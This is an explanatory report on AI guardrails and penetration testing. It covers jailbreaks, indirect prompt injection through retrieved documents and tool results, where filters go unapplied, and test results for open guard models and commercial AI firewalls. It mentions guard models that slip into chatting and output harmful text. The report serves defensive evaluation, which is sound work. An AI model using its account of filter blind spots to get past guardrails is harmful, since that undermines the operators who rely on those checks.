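# AI guardrails and AI penetration testing: what current practice can and cannot verify

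## What guardrails, AI penetration tests and assurance reports are

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Its developer usually trains it to refuse certain requests. This training sometimes fails, and it does not cover the specific rules of a bank or hospital that later builds the model into a product, so organisations add guardrails. Guardrails are controls, separate from the model's training, that inspect or restrict its inputs, outputs or actions. An AI penetration test is a time-limited, scoped attempt to break the security of a deployed AI application, including the software around the model. An assurance report presents the conclusion of an assurance engagement, in which an independent party examines a claim against stated criteria for others, such as customers or a regulator.

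### One request through a guarded chatbot

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with access to its internal documents and email system. An employee asks it to summarise a supplier's latest offer and send the summary to a colleague in finance. The chatbot's software places this message after a system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's developer wrote.

An input filter inspects the message before the model receives it. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, part of the documentation for the chip maker's guardrail software, the filter can pass the message, alter it (for example, by masking a customer's name) or reject it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs all of a customer's configured checks in parallel to save time.

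The software then searches the company's documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A filter can inspect these passages too. Many systems probably lack one, since NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output filters as the most common kinds, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a developer can check only the user's own words and not the search results. In the example, the supplier's offer would then go uninspected, although it is the only text in the prompt that an outsider wrote.

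The model receives the system prompt, the employee's message and the supplier's text as one sequence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security faults in such applications to data and instructions sharing a channel, which lets text that the developer meant as data act as an instruction. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old fault in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

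To send the email, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the data to pass to it. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. A system that loops between a model and its tools is an agent. According to Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, a guardrail can scan at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Scanning at the two tool points is a preview feature for agents and happens only if the developer switches it on. In Microsoft's example, an agent's violence filter scans the user's question and the final answer but not the tool calls or tool responses between them. An agent's guardrail replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so a strict setting on the model does not protect an agent that has a laxer one.

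Last, an output filter inspects the answer, and the system writes a log. NIST counts logging among the defences because it lets an operator find attempted and successful attacks afterwards, then ban the account or repair the fault. Logs also pose a privacy risk because they may contain blocked text in readable form. AWS lets customers turn off its invocation logs for that reason, but a customer who does so loses some of the evidence of what the filter stopped.

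### What each kind of guardrail inspects

Microsoft (2025) divides the defences it uses to protect its own products into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model behaves partly at random. The guarantee does not extend to other attacks.

| Kind of guardrail | What it inspects | Deterministic? |
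|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules and patterns | Exact words, or strings of a fixed form such as an account number | Yes, for the listed strings |
| Guard models | The content of a prompt or response, for signs of a forbidden category | No |
| General models as judges | A prompt or response, against a policy in ordinary language | No |
| Tool permissions | Which tool, data and user an action involves, whatever the text | Yes, for the actions they rule out |

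A keyword rule catches a listed word every time but misses the same idea in other words. Harmful text also doesn't always contain telltale words. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, give the example of medical or financial advice that is wrong but plausible. They work for a vendor of AI governance services and have an interest in finding guardrails insufficient, but the example still holds.

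A guard model is a classifier trained to label a prompt or response as allowed or forbidden. It can recognise a forbidden request that is not on any list, but it sometimes blocks allowed text and lets forbidden text through. Some classifiers always give the same text the same label, but they are still not deterministic in Microsoft's sense, because nobody can say beforehand which texts they will mislabel.

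Other systems use a general language model to check the text against a written policy, so the policy can be changed by editing a paragraph. But these detectors are language models, like the models they monitor, and NIST warns that they are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs.

Permissions do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. If the chatbot's account cannot open the payroll folder, an instruction in the supplier's offer cannot change that. Microsoft also blocks certain routes by which data could leave a conversation, such as images that load from an outside server. It advises developers to give agents few privileges, for short periods, because it expects some attacks to get through. For risky actions that no rule can settle in advance, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot in Outlook, for example, drafts an email but a person has to send it, which stops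 an attack only if that person reads the draft.

### Attacks and the people who test for them

A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model produce output its policy forbids. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a safeguard across most forbidden requests, so it is far more serious than one that works for a single question. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user, as when the employee in the example tries to override the system prompt, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. A hostile supplier could hide such text in the offer, making the employee the victim of an attack they might never see.

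In AI red-teaming, people or software attack an AI model or system to see whether it will behave in harmful or unauthorised ways. The target may be a model with no application around it, whereas an AI penetration test always covers a deployed application, including its logins, permissions and connections to other systems. In practice the two overlap, and sellers use the names loosely. "AI penetration testing" can also mean using AI agents to attack ordinary networks and websites in search of weaknesses, which is unrelated to testing an AI system.

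Ordinary penetration testing relies on the same input producing the same output. SC Media, a security trade publication, points out that this fails for language models, because an attack may work once and fail on the next run even though nobody has changed the system. Testers therefore need to measure how often an attack succeeds, not just whether it does. A successful attack can also do more than manipulate the model's output. Microsoft lists, among the possible results of an indirect injection, an application that runs the attacker's commands with the user's privileges. SC Media's claim that success against an AI system never means gaining system privileges is therefore too strong.

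Any such test assumes a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and how many attempts they get. A jailbreaker only needs to be able to send queries. An attacker using indirect prompt injection must control something the model will read, but may have no account on the system. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the defence's responses and changes the attack accordingly, as real attackers often can.

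### Two rates, and what they count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a grader (a person, rule or model) counts as successful. The choice between attempts and goals can change the figure greatly. For example, a tester might make 20 attempts at each of 50 forbidden goals, or 1,000 attempts in all. If 30 attempts succeed, spread over 25 goals, the success rate is 3% by attempt and 50% by goal.

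The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or outputs that a guardrail blocks. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so neither rate is very informative alone. Even a low false positive rate can mean blocking far more harmless requests than attacks. If a service receives 100,000 requests a day, ten of them attacks, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 1,000 harmless requests to stop at most ten attacks. Operators respond by changing the threshold at which the filter acts, and NIST therefore recommends evaluating a defence's robustness together with its other qualities.

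### Three claims that a test might support

One successful attack is enough to prove that a fault exists, provided that the grader was right and the tester recorded the conditions. A penetration test mostly delivers a list of such faults, which the client can then repair. A fault's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the system doesn't have it, because the testers may have run out of time before reaching it.

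To support the claim that a control works on particular inputs, a tester needs defined sets of attacks and harmless inputs, and the control's error rate on each. The result applies only to the version and setting tested. How far it extends to other inputs depends on how closely the test set resembles them.

Failed attacks, however many, cannot establish that no practical attack exists, which is what a buyer would most like to hear. NIST notes that evaluations may miss vulnerabilities open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck", and that they measure a system at one moment, before new attack techniques appear. Design can sometimes rule out one outcome completely. For example, a chatbot without an email tool cannot send email through that tool, whatever anyone writes to it. The evidence for this comes from examining the chatbot's permissions, and it does not rule out any other outcome.

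An assurance engagement can examine any of these, or something more limited, such as whether the company runs its filter on every request. The assurer could reach a favourable conclusion on that last point even if the filter stops very little. The reader has to check the claim, the criteria and the level of assurance, which determines how much work the assurer does to support the conclusion.

### What a clean result leaves open

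Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. A later attempt could still succeed, just as an operation that has not yet gone wrong still could. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, describes a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983: after n cases without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. For 300 failed attempts, that bound is about 1%.

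If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. This value is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Even at n = 30, the exact bound is 9.5% and the approximation gives 10%. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 300 attempts would have no successes. A test with no successes does not show that the rate is 1% or that it is zero.

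Attackers seldom stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester would need to show that p is about 0.05% or lower, which takes some 5,800 attempts without a success. Query limits and bans on suspicious accounts help by reducing k, even where they don't change p.

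The 63% comes from putting the first formula's bound into the second, so it is the worst case that 300 clean attempts leave open, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that 95% bounds can mislead when analysts use them in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of them makes the result even more pessimistic. Multiplying the failure rates of separate defences can instead understate the risk. Two defences that each let through 1% of attacks let through one in 10,000 together only if they fail independently, and a judge built on the same kind of model as the chatbot may well not fail independently of it.

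Both formulas assume independent attempts with a constant probability of success. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states these conditions for the 3/n rule, along with the condition that each trial has only two outcomes. Guardrail tests fit none of these conditions well. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are much closer to one independent attempt than to 300. The repeated-attempts formula overstates the chances of an attacker who resends an identical message to a keyword filter, since repeating it achieves nothing, and understates the chances of one who learns from each refusal, since p then rises. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports zero events. The same check is needed for guardrail tests, because a grader that overlooks successful attacks will produce a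 clean result from a broken system.

Applying the figures to real attackers also requires assuming that the test attempts come from the same distribution as real attacks. A tester who samples from a public collection can bound the success rate of attacks like those in the collection, but the bound does not apply to an attacker who writes new ones.

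## Ten open guard models tested on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Many developers let anyone download their guard models, so outsiders can measure how much worse these models do on new prompts than on prompts from a public collection. Young (2025) did this for ten models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best performer classified 91% of the public prompts correctly, but only 34% of the new ones. The difference comes partly from how developers build guard models and partly from how Young built the test.

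### How developers build a guard model

Most guard models follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) began with a taxonomy of six kinds of harm to detect: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. For each category they wrote guidelines on what to allow and what to flag. They then took opening prompts from conversations collected by the AI developer Anthropic, generated replies with a Llama model, and had Meta's own red team label every prompt and reply. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs, in which 3,915 prompts concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned self-harm.

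Inan and colleagues used three quarters of the pairs for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The finished guard reads the category descriptions and a conversation, then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the correct answer to "safe", to teach the model to apply the policy it was given rather than a fixed one.

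A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the guard's verdict also comes with a score, the probability that its first word is "unsafe". The software blocks an item when this score is above a threshold that the operator picks. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of harmful items that the guard catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An F1 score applies to only one threshold, which may not be the one a customer uses. *FanarGuard* (2025), on a moderation filter for Arabic, therefore gives results at both a fixed midpoint and a tuned threshold.

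Two years before Young's test, Inan and colleagues compared Meta's Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation tool using the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect score. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts labelled under Meta's policy, 0.847 on a set that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. OpenAI's tool scored 0.764, 0.856 and 0.588 on the same three sets. Each company's tool scored higher than the other's on data labelled under its own company's policy.

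### The current open families

Meta has since released Llama Guard 3 and 4. Other guard models include Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy supplied by the user. Newer guards cover more specialised work. *UniGuard* (2026) compares its own guard with AgentDoG, which checks the record of an agent's tool use for risks, and with PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, which detect breaches of a given policy.

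Alibaba expanded the recipe for Qwen3Guard, training it on over 1.19 million examples, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Many of these were written by language models and labelled by a vote among language models. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreaks, which the original Llama Guard lacked, and a third label, "controversial", for content on which policies differ. To find such content, the Qwen team split the data in two, trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, and ran both on the other half. They labelled an item controversial if the two models disagreed. Operators can block controversial items in strict mode or allow them in loose mode.

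The 8-billion-parameter version's scores depend heavily on the mode. On Aegis, an NVIDIA benchmark with a strict policy, its F1 is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the more permissive ToxicChat, its F1 is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Its headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, as the Qwen team states under the table. An operator has to choose one mode without knowing which benchmark the traffic will resemble. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older rival in the same table.

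### Young's test

Young's harmful prompts came from the academic benchmark JailbreakBench, jailbreaks that internet users had shared in 2022 and 2023, and a third public collection of jailbreaks. The harmless ones came from ordinary conversations in the OpenAssistant project. Young's team also wrote 145 new prompts, many of which presented a harmful request as research, corporate security testing or customer service. The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445, apparently because 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts were left out. If so, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmful (62%), compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93%).

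Young ran each prompt through each guard once. Because the guards word their verdicts differently, Young wrote rules to sort their answers into "refuse" and "allow" based on a yes or no, a tagged score, a safety label or, if none of these appeared, keywords. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the sorted answer matched the expected one.

| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
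|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
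| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% | not given | not given |

The middle of this ranking is not very reliable. When Young tried seven wordings of the instructions on five of the guards, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The test also excluded attackers who adapt their prompts after a refusal, and commercial filters, whose terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

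### What could cause the gap

Young mainly suspects contamination, meaning that the guards were trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. A guard that has memorised the answers will do well on those prompts but will have learned little that helps with others. Young concedes that the results cannot prove this, and there are several other possible explanations.

One explanation for the gap is the mix of prompts. Llama Guard 3-8B allows almost everything, so it does badly on any set that is mostly harmful. If it caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and allowed 97.3% of harmless ones in both sets, its accuracy would still fall from about 51% to 27%, which accounts for nearly all of its 26-point gap. By the same calculation, the mix accounts for only about 3 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point gap. The margin of error on the new prompts, about 8 points either way, is also too small to explain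 Qwen3Guard's gap.

The new prompts may also be harder, or wrongly labelled. Young's team wrote them in styles they expected to succeed, and the guards misjudged 97% of the prompts with a corporate framing. Some of the published examples look harmless, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a refund after the deadline. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard trained to detect violence and weapons has no reason to block a refund request.

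Distribution shift, a difference in kind between training data and test data, can produce a large gap in scores even when a model has memorised nothing. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained the same base model in the same way on three different data sets. On ToxicChat's test prompts, the version trained on ToxicChat's training data had an F1 of 82.3, and the version trained on WildGuard's data had 68.0. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same design with another training method and reports almost the same difference, 83.7 against 69.3.

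There is direct evidence of contamination in other guards, though its effect varies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports finding test items in its guard's training data. The guard caught 99.6% of the attacks in the affected category, but removing that category from the test lowered overall recall only from 0.806 to 0.784. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a detector that scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. However, the detector is meant to spot prompt injection, and many JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful requests, so it may have failed because the test asked for something else. *GuardNet* also treats JailbreakBench as unseen, whereas Young counts it as familiar, and the fact that a collection is public doesn't establish that a particular guard trained on it.

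Qwen3Guard's gap probably has several of these causes. A tester could separate them only with new prompts that match the public ones in style, difficulty and share of harmful items, and Young's prompts do not. The cause matters less to a buyer, because a score on public prompts is a poor predictor of performance on new ones under any of these explanations.

Young goes further and recommends judging guards mainly by how small the gap is. This seems a mistake, because an inaccurate guard can also have a small gap. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B has the smallest gap, 6.5 points, but it classified only 56% of public prompts and 50% of new ones correctly. A guard that decided by coin toss would have no gap, and one that blocked everything would score 93% on the new prompts.

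### Guards that answer the prompt

Two of the guards sometimes replied to the prompt, as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it. Young calls this "helpful mode" and found it in 13.6% of Nemotron Safety Guard's responses and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2-5B's. Some replies contained content the guard should have blocked, such as a complete fake news article. The percentages are approximate because software identified the cases by looking for long, conversational answers, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

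This probably happens because developers build guards from general language models, which keep the ability to chat. Inan and colleagues had warned in 2023 that Llama Guard might produce unsafe text if prompted as a chatbot. Young argues that the failure turns a defence into a means of attack. That would be true if the application showed users the guard's output, but most applications have no reason to.

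The more common danger is that the guard gives no readable verdict. In Young's main table, Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught only 49.9% of harmful prompts, but in the error analysis it allowed only 12.5%. Both figures can be right only if the sorting rules could not read the guard's answers to the rest, more than a third of the harmful prompts. These prompts would get through unless the software blocks any prompt that has no verdict. Developers can also prevent the problem by reading the score from the first word's probability, as with Llama Guard, or by restricting the guard's output to the permitted labels, as Islam and colleagues do.

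### Verdicts that change when documents arrive

Young tested the guards on single prompts without surrounding text. In an application that uses retrieval, a guard may receive the prompt together with several pages of text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change the guard's verdict. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and attached the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia to each. Five guards (Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards) then classified every query with and without the passages.

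The guards' verdicts on queries flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Every query was harmful, so the right answer never changed, and 72% of the flips went from right to wrong. When the guards judged a model's reply instead of the user's query, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. She and colleagues labelled 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. Llama Guard 4, the least stable guard on queries, was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies, so a buyer can't infer a guard's stability on one from its stability on the other.

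A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more passages caused few others. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones made some guards flip less often and others more often. Asking the OpenAI models to reason for longer, or telling the guards about the added context, helped only slightly.

An operator can avoid the problem for queries by sending the guard only the user's words, but the retrieved documents then need a separate check.

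### Newer error rates, and errors in the answer key

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on model responses to nine types of attack. Three people had labelled each response under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Llama Guard 4 missed 21% of the harmful responses and flagged 17% of the harmless ones. WildGuard missed 6% and flagged 15%, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 10% and flagged 7%. However, gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because its instructions follow the same MLCommons policy as the labels. ShieldGemma-9B missed more than 96% of the harmful responses.

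All such rates depend on the labels being right. Suleymanov and colleagues compared their own system's verdicts with benchmark labels and published cases in which they think the label is wrong. In one, the benchmark JailJudge labels as safe a response that recommends a kitchen remedy for diabetes. In another, also labelled safe, a model agrees to write fake news that would cause panic. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how often the labels are wrong, and they come from the makers of a competing guard. Models that grade red-teaming results make the same kind of error.

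Other disagreements arise because policies differ, and neither side is mistaken. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven benchmarks and keeps each one's original labels, because the benchmarks define "unsafe" differently. The Qwen team found that WildGuard matches Aegis's labels well but blocks too much when judged by the labels in OpenAI's moderation set. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that these inconsistent taxonomies make it unclear whether guards generalise at all. They built a benchmark of 32,460 human-labelled samples using a single set of 15 categories. This makes guards easier to compare, but a company with a different policy would still have to label some of its own traffic.

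### Most alarms can be false even when the guard is good

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Its guard catches 99% of malicious prompts and has a false positive rate of 1%, which is far better than any model in Young's table. The guard would flag 990 of the 1,000 malicious prompts, but it would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

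In general, if m is the share of malicious prompts, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, precision is dm / (dm + f(1 − m)). When m is very small, most alarms are false unless f is very small too. In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct. Young found that Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of harmful prompts and misjudged 8.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, there would be 820 correct alarms and about 88,000 false ones, if every misjudged harmless prompt led to a block.

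Benchmarks don't show this because so many of their items are harmful. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counts 362 harmful prompts among the 2,853 in ToxicChat's test set and 233 among the 359 in the Aegis test set. The guard in the example would have a precision of about 94% on ToxicChat and about 99% on Aegis.

Whether 9,990 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm triggers a slower second check, users may never notice. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from a million prompts takes 183 hours. If the software refuses every flagged prompt, nearly 10,000 legitimate requests fail.

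A test of ordinary size can't measure a guard's false positive rate precisely beforehand. Young's set has 510 harmless prompts. If a guard wrongly blocks 5 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Label errors also make the measured rate less accurate. If 1% of the prompts labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect guard would appear to have a false positive rate of 1%.

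## Laboratory tests of commercial AI firewalls

Young tested only open guard models, so buyers who want figures for commercial products must rely largely on vendors and testing laboratories. Many of these products are sold as AI firewalls, which are guardrails that sit between an application and its model and inspect traffic in both directions.

### F5's score of 98.36%

F5, a US company that sells products for running and protecting web applications, engaged SecureIQLab, a testing laboratory in Texas, to attack its AI Guardrails product. According to F5 (2026), the product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 adversarial inputs (98.36%) in ten categories. F5 states on its download page that it took no part in designing or running the test. It doesn't mention a fee, but companies normally pay the laboratories they engage.

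F5 calls the inputs "real-world attack simulations" but doesn't explain where they came from. If SecureIQLab took many of them from public collections, F5's developers may have trained the product on the same texts, as Young suspected had happened with the open guards. If software generated thousands of variants from a few hundred originals, the test contained far fewer than 19,679 independent attacks.

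F5's public summaries also leave out the product's settings, the share of harmless traffic it blocked, and whether testers reworded blocked inputs and tried again. The false positive rate is the most serious omission, because a high block rate means little without it. A buyer should look for these details in the full report, which F5 offers for download.

The large number of inputs makes the sampling error very small. The product missed 323 of 19,679 inputs, a rate p of 1.64%. The usual 95% margin for a proportion is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of inputs, or about 0.2 percentage points either way. This margin covers only the chance variation that would appear if SecureIQLab drew the same number of inputs again, independently and from the same source, and not a change in the kind of attack.

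Such a change may explain the lower score in a second SecureIQLab test, which combined AI Guardrails with F5's web application firewall, a product that filters ordinary web traffic. F5 reports that the web firewall alone stopped 19% of attacks on language models, and the two products together stopped 97%. Together they stopped 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% in the larger test, so the miss rate was more than seven times as high. F5 doesn't say how many prompt injections the second test included. If there were only 20, a single miss would produce a score of 95%, and a product with the larger test's miss rate would miss at least one about 13% of the time. If there were several hundred, the lower score would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

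F5 reports that 93.4% of harmless traffic was correctly allowed in the second test, but this figure is for the web firewall, not AI Guardrails.

### Categories and repeated attempts

F5's blog post gives scores for five of the ten categories in the larger test: 99.72% for toxic output, 99.67% for harmful content and bias, 99.33% for prompt injection, 99.01% for leaks of sensitive data, and 98.68% for excessive agency, in which an AI agent acts beyond its authority. All five are above the overall score, so the combined score for the other five must be below it. If the ten categories were equal in size, the five published scores would account for about 71 of the 323 misses, and the other five categories would average about 97.4%.

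The download page also gives a score of 95.7% for "unsafe outputs", which the blog post omits. This may be one of the five unquoted categories, or it may be a mistake, since the blog post's toxic output category sounds similar and has a much higher score.

If each attempt independently has a 1.64% chance of success, the repeated-attempts formula gives an attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The 1.64% is an average, however, and the chance varies between real attempts. For 50 attempts, the formula gives 13% at the miss rate for toxic output and 89% at the miss rate for unsafe outputs.

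The misses may also be concentrated within a category. Suppose all 323 misses used one technique that the product never detects. An attacker who knew the technique would succeed on the first attempt, while one who used only other techniques would fail all 50 times. The 56% therefore does not predict any particular attacker's chance of success, but it does show that a miss rate below 2% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

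### SecureIQLab's own test plan

In March 2026, SecureIQLab also published a plan to test AI firewalls at its own expense. The plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists 18 products under consideration, including products from F5, Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Its 32 scenarios include eight on what users send to the model, 13 on what the model returns, and three on the documents that an application retrieves.

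The remaining eight scenarios measure false positives with harmless requests that resemble attacks. In one, an employee asks about training material that discusses prompt injection. Others include a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card number, or a long contract to be summarised. These are harder to classify than random harmless prompts, so a product's error rate on them would probably overstate the share of everyday traffic it blocks.

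SecureIQLab planned to install each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and disclose any departure from them. It would attack each product with both scripts and human testers, and run each test case several times. The plan is much more detailed than what F5 discloses about the test it commissioned, but it leaves out the number of runs and how the laboratory would score an attack that succeeds in only some of them. Readers have to contact SecureIQLab for details of the scenarios.

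For each attack, a product would score 100% for blocking and logging it, 75% for only blocking it, 25% for only logging it, and 0% for doing neither. SecureIQLab (2026) defends the penalty for silent blocking by arguing that a security team cannot investigate an attack without an alert. This is reasonable, but it means the score is not a block rate. A product that blocks every attack but logs none would score 75%. So would a product that blocks and logs three quarters of equally weighted attacks and neither blocks nor logs the rest, although it would leave its customers much less safe. Buyers would need separate figures for blocking and logging.

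The plan also weights results by risk but doesn't give the weights. Its scoring table covers only threats, so it's unclear how wrongly blocking a harmless request would affect a product's score. At least two scenarios depend heavily on the application around the firewall. One checks whether the application safely handles web code the model writes, and a customer might fix unsafe handling without a firewall.

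### What AMTSO compliance certifies

SecureIQLab says its plan complies with the testing standard of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry association to which the laboratory belongs. The standard covers how a laboratory conducts and discloses a test. In the plan, SecureIQLab promises to announce the test publicly, treat all products fairly and equally, and disclose its funding, any material conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the test's design.

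John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, said in a SecureIQLab (2026) announcement about an earlier test of cloud firewalls that buyers should first ask whether a laboratory applied its method equally to every product. He said the standard exists to answer that question. Compliance with the standard therefore doesn't certify that the attacks are difficult or realistic, or that a product with a high score is safe.

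The compliance statement is also self-reported. SecureIQLab signed it before testing began, affirming "to the best of my knowledge and belief" that the plan complied on that date. The signed page carries the identification number of the earlier cloud firewall test, which differs from the number in AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the association's public entry for the AI firewall test. The error doesn't affect the method, but a careful check of the document would have caught it.

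Equal treatment can also encourage laboratories to use fixed attacks, because sending identical inputs is the easiest way to show that every product faced the same test. In a statement from SecureIQLab (2026), Ahmed Garhy, its vice president of engineering, warned that a platform relying on static scripts "will fall behind before results are published". He was promoting the company's own platform, which uses AI agents to generate and adapt its tests. A laboratory could instead give each product's attackers equal time and tools, but it would then have to show that differences in the attackers' skill or luck had not decided the ranking.

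### Twelve web firewalls and a ceiling of 100%

AMTSO lists 20 July 2026 as the publication date for the AI firewall test, and SecureIQLab promised results before the Black Hat security conference in early August. Searches in early October 2026 found no published results. The test may be late, since SecureIQLab had allowed for schedule changes, or the searches may have missed the results. There is no basis yet for ranking the 18 products by this method.

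In August, SecureIQLab did release results from another test of 12 web application firewalls. SecureIQLab (2026) had announced that it would fund the test itself and that the test would cover attacks on language models for the first time. The test included only two of the ten risks on a list by OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation: prompt injection and the unsafe handling of a model's output.

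SecureIQLab reports that nine of the 12 products scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. The products averaged 99.4% on unsafe output handling. The laboratory did not count these results towards the products' overall security scores.

Nine products had perfect scores on the prompt injection test, so it cannot rank them against each other. They might all be excellent, but so many perfect scores suggest that the attacks were mostly familiar or easy to recognise. Harder attacks would probably separate the products. The attacks may still have required some specialised detection, since F5's web firewall alone had stopped only 19% of attacks in the same two categories in its separate test. SecureIQLab's announcement doesn't give the number of prompt injections among its 1,608 attacks. If there were 100, a product with a perfect score could still miss up to about 3% of similar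 attacks.

Even an easy test can expose a weak product. The lowest scorer failed badly on attacks that nine competitors stopped completely, which is a good reason not to rely on it for this purpose. Buyers may need the individual vendor reports to identify this product, because SecureIQLab publishes some detailed results only in those reports.

The products also differed greatly on harmless traffic. Each received the same 1,452 ordinary requests. Four products blocked none, the median product blocked nine, and the worst blocked 275, or 18.9%. SecureIQLab separately scored the harmless requests in the language model part of the test, but there were only 35, so a product that blocked none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 8%.

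### Unit 42's comparison of three cloud platforms

In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it did not name. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers tests completed before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have changed considerably since then.

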